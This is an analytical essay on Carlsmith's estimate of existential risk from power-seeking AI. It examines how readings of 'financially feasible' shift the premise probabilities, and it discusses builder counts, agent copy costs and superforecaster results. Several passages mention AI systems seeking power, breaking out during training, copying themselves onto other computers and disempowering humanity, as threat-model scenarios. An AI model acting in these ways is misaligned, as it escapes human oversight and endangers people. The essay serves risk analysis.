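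The incentives premise therefore depends on what APS systems cost relative to AI systems that lack one of the three properties, and none of the three benchmarks includes this comparison. If a task is worth $1,000, an APS system that does it for $300 passes the value benchmark, whatever simpler systems cost. But a buyer has no reason to choose the APS system if a simpler system does the task equally well for $200, and a strong reason to choose it if the simpler system costs $900.

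Some cheap alternatives may themselves be APS systems. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with four simple systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. No single system pursues the company's long-term earnings, but the combination does, and it therefore has agentic planning and strategic awareness. If the four systems cost less than one large model, that would be a reason to build an APS system out of parts. People could do some of the work instead, but he thinks that as the systems get faster, employers will come under pressure to remove the slower humans.

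He expects APS systems mainly because they would be useful, and puts less weight on their relative cost. He says he would take substantial comfort from learning that they weren't uniquely useful for any task people want done. But people could still choose a slightly less useful system that costs a tenth as much, so the argument from usefulness also depends partly on cost.

### The same product from different numbers

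Carlsmith's credences for the first two premises multiply to 0.52, and his credences for the other four multiply to 0.0988. The product of these two numbers is his total of about 5.1 percent.

A reader who uses the budget benchmark should be more confident in the capability premise than one who uses the value benchmark, but less confident that strong incentives follow from that premise. The credences in the table, apart from Carlsmith's own, are illustrative.

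| Meaning used for the capability premise | Meaning used for the incentives premise | Credences | Product | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's, undefined | The same | 0.65 × 0.80 | 0.52 | 5.1% |
| Somebody could pay | The same | 0.80 × 0.65 | 0.52 | 5.1% |
| Profitable | The same | 0.55 × 0.945 | 0.52 | 5.1% |
| Somebody could pay | Carlsmith's | 0.80 × 0.80 | 0.64 | 6.3% |
| Profitable | Carlsmith's | 0.55 × 0.80 | 0.44 | 4.3% |
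| Somebody could pay | Profitable | 0.80 × 0.945 | 0.76 | 7.5% |
| Profitable | Somebody could pay | 0.55 × 0.65 | 0.36 | 3.5% |

Each of the top three rows uses one meaning of "financially feasible" throughout, and the final figure is the same in all three. In the other four, the second credence rests on a different assumption from the first, so their product isn't a meaningful probability. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.945 leaves out the question of whether a system that somebody could pay for would be worth the money, while multiplying 0.55 by 0.65 deducts for unprofitable systems twice.

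This mistake is easy to make because Carlsmith doesn't specify which meaning his own figures assume. A reader might think 65 percent is too low, since some government could surely afford an APS system by 2070. Raising it to 80 percent and leaving the other five numbers alone gives a result of 6.3 percent. But if the extra 15 percentage points come entirely from cases in which only a government could afford the system and it would lose money, few of them involve strong incentives, so the 80 percent assigned to the incentives premise is now too high.

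One remedy is to estimate the two premises together, by asking how likely it is that by 2070 somebody will be able to pay for an APS system and have a strong reason to. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith acknowledges questions about "multiple-stage" fallacies, in which splitting a claim into many parts produces a misleadingly low overall probability. He points to an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, but also warns that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things must be true. For cost, a combined estimate seems safer because the two premises overlap so much.

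### Systems built at a loss

The product should stay the same only if both meanings pick out the same cases in which people have strong incentives. Assume that anyone who would profit from an APS system can also raise the money for it. Every profitable system is then one that somebody could pay for, and the two products differ by a single term:

P(payable and incentives) − P(profitable and incentives) = P(payable, unprofitable and incentives)

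The term on the right covers systems that somebody has strong reasons to build at a loss, and it is zero in the table's second and third rows. In those rows, the budget benchmark raises the probability of the capability premise by 25 percentage points (from 0.55 to 0.80), but only by adding cases without strong incentives to build the systems.

Zero is probably too low. A state might build a loss-making system for its army, and Carlsmith lists power for one's country, prestige and the thrill of scientific progress alongside profit among the motives for deployment. Suppose somebody has strong incentives in a fifth of those loss-making cases, or 5 percentage points. The product under the budget benchmark rises to 0.57, and the final figure rises to 5.6 percent if the later credences stay the same. Under the value benchmark, with value measured by profit, the final figure is still 5.1 percent,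 because it leaves out catastrophes caused by unprofitable systems.

Catastrophes that the strict meaning excludes would be just as real, so someone who prefers that meaning should treat the resulting estimate as a lower bound. Carlsmith does much the same with his own total when he adds a little for scenarios outside his premises.

Under a strict enough meaning, the joint credence in the capability and incentives premises cannot reach 0.52. Someone who reads the cost clause as the labour benchmark might give the capability premise only 40 percent. The incentives premise would then need a credence of 1.3, which is impossible. This reader can give the two premises together at most 0.40, and the argument's conclusion at most 4.0 percent. The gap between 0.52 and 0.40 would come from systems that cost more than human workers but that somebody badly wants anyway, such as a superhuman military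 planner.

The later credences may also change. Each one is an average over the cases in which the earlier premises hold, and the budget benchmark counts cases where the systems have few owners and few copies. If catastrophe were half as likely in the 5 percentage points of loss-making cases as in the others, those cases would add about a quarter of a percentage point, and the total would be 5.4 percent instead of 5.6.

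### How many actors can build one

Carlsmith expects that once some actors can create APS systems, a growing number will be able to unless somebody actively prevents it. The more actors there are, the more their judgement and motives will vary. Some will be overconfident that their system is safe, some will care more about profit or power than about harm to others, and some will operate where regulation and liability are weak. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

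If each of n builders independently has a probability q of deploying a dangerous system, the probability that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 5 percent, the probability is about 10 percent for two builders, 40 percent for ten and 92 percent for fifty. Two forecasters who are equally sure that somebody can pay for an APS system could therefore reach very different conclusions about the fourth premise if one pictures two states and the other pictures fifty companies.

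The formula exaggerates the difference, because builders don't succeed or fail independently. Carlsmith points out that they all face the same underlying difficulty in making systems safe. If a cheap and reliable method exists, all fifty may use it, and if no one can solve the problem, two builders may be enough to cause a disaster. The number of builders matters most between these extremes, when making systems safe is possible but requires care that some builders won't take.

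A high price doesn't ensure caution either. Carlsmith describes how competitors can push each other to accept more risk, because safety work takes time they could use to get ahead. Two hostile governments could do this as easily as fifty companies, though they would find it easier to negotiate limits because only two parties would have to agree.

Under the budget benchmark, the capability premise can also become true before anyone can afford to build a safe APS system. Carlsmith observes that making a technology that works is generally easier than making one that also meets a safety standard. Suppose an APS system costs $50 billion, making it safe costs another $10 billion, and the richest builder can raise $55 billion. Building an APS system is then financially feasible, but only without the safety work, which makes the third premise more likely to hold. A builder that could raise $60 billion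 could afford a safe system, though it may still decide to save the $10 billion.

### How many copies can run

The number of copies depends on inference cost. An agent that costs $10 an hour and runs without stopping costs $87,600 a year. It works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, so matching one employee's hours costs about $21,000 a year. A million such agents cost $87.6 billion a year.

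Few organisations could afford to run a million agents at $10 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If Anthropic had spent all of that on agents at the same hourly price, it could have run about 450,000. A large state could afford the full million, and so could some of the biggest technology companies if they gave up much of their other investment.

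Chips are less of a constraint at this price. Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates the number of AI chips from projected 2025 to 2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and multiplies it by the number of agents each chip can run at once. For today's leading models, this gives the 33 to 171 million copies mentioned earlier. Running constantly, these copies would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

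A million agents would therefore take up between 0.6 and 3 percent of the capacity for leading models. Running all 33 to 171 million at $10 an hour would cost between $2.9 trillion and $15 trillion a year, and the higher figure is about half of what the United States produces annually, so money would run out long before chips did. Li and Bye describe the same problem for sellers. If only a fifth of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas continued fivefold growth would take the leading developers' revenues to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. They warn that demand may not keep up, leaving a glut of agents. A glut would presumably lower prices, so the same budget would pay for more copies.

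These estimates are for current models and measure the number of agents and hours, not the quality of the work. An APS system might need far more computing power per copy. At $10,000 an hour, $87.6 billion would pay for a thousand copies instead of a million. If each copy also used a thousand times as much of the chips' capacity, those chips could run only 33,000 to 171,000 copies. Both the cheaper and the more expensive system are financially feasible to build under the budget benchmark as long as somebody can raise the money to train them, but only the cheaper one is likely to qualify under the labour benchmark.

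A builder that owns its training chips can use them to run copies once training ends. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that GPT-4's developer could have run about 300,000 copies of it in parallel, each producing ten words a second. It also quotes a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the resources used to train a future powerful model could run millions of copies. If this holds for APS systems, a builder that can afford to train one on its own chips can also afford to run many copies. A builder that rents its chips has to keep paying for them to run copies after training.

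AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent systems at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast assumes that developers will first make large gains in efficiency, and it covers a single scenario, so it deserves less weight than estimates based on existing models. But if it were even roughly right, running costs would hardly limit the number of copies, and a company's most important agents might never appear in its sales figures.

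The number of copies affects the fourth and fifth premises because damage and loss of control can add up across many systems. Suppose each agent has a one in 100 million chance per hour of encountering a situation in which it seeks power. If a thousand agents run for a year, there is about an 8 percent chance of at least one such event. With a million agents, the expected number is about 88. A single event might do little harm, but Carlsmith stresses that small risks from many separate decisions can accumulate into a catastrophe that no single system caused. Copies of one model also share its faults, so a situation that misleads one may mislead thousands at once.

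If "financially feasible" covers the cost of inference as well as training, the premise leaves out part of the risk, because a laboratory might lose control of an APS system that it could afford to train but not to sell as a service. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for cases where a system gains influence in the outside world by breaking out during training or testing, before anyone has decided to release it. He also notes that a system skilled at hacking could copy itself onto other people's computers.

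### How reviewers and forecasters read the clause

People who estimate the argument's probabilities for themselves have often changed the event they were forecasting. One early reader of Carlsmith's draft argued that its 5 percent estimate was too low, starting from the chance that somebody would have made APS systems by 2035, which he put at at least 10 percent even on Carlsmith's views. Carlsmith's reply referred instead to the chance that such systems would be possible and financially feasible by then. Neither discussed the change of wording, but it affects the calculation. If there is a 10 percent chance that the systems become possible and financially feasible, and an 80 percent chance that there are then strong incentives to build them, the chance that somebody makes them is probably no more than about 8 percent. The reader put the chance of catastrophe at about half once the systems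 exist, so the risk from systems made by 2035 would be at most about 4 percent instead of 5.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probabilities of its premises. Carlsmith (2023) described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The superforecasters gave the whole argument a probability of 1 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent. They gave 25 percent to the fourth premise, 5 percent to the fifth, and 40 percent to the sixth, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimates for these three were 65, 40, and 95 percent.

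We can't tell from these figures which meaning of "financially feasible" the superforecasters had in mind. We also can't work out their credence in the first premise by dividing the group's total by the other credences, because the last three alone multiply to 0.5 percent, which is already less than the total of 1 percent. The total evidently isn't the product of the group's separate answers. This can happen when a group figure is a median, because the product of medians doesn't generally equal the median of the products.

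In a supplementary question, the superforecasters also gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070. This isn't their credence in the capability premise, because an APS system needs to excel only at some powerful tasks. Conditional on AGI by 2070, they gave a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2.4 percent, more than twice their figure for the six premises, but the later deadline and the looser description of the catastrophe could explain the difference.

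Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ by much more than the cost clause is likely to explain through the first two premises. Mixing up the clause's meanings moved the total from 5.1 percent to between 3.5 and 7.5 percent, while replacing his 40 percent for disempowerment with their 5 percent divides the total by eight. The clause could still explain some of the disagreement indirectly, since a forecaster who pictured a handful of very expensive systems would have good reason to doubt that they could disempower everyone. To find out, Good Judgment would have had to ask the superforecasters how many builders and copies they were imagining.
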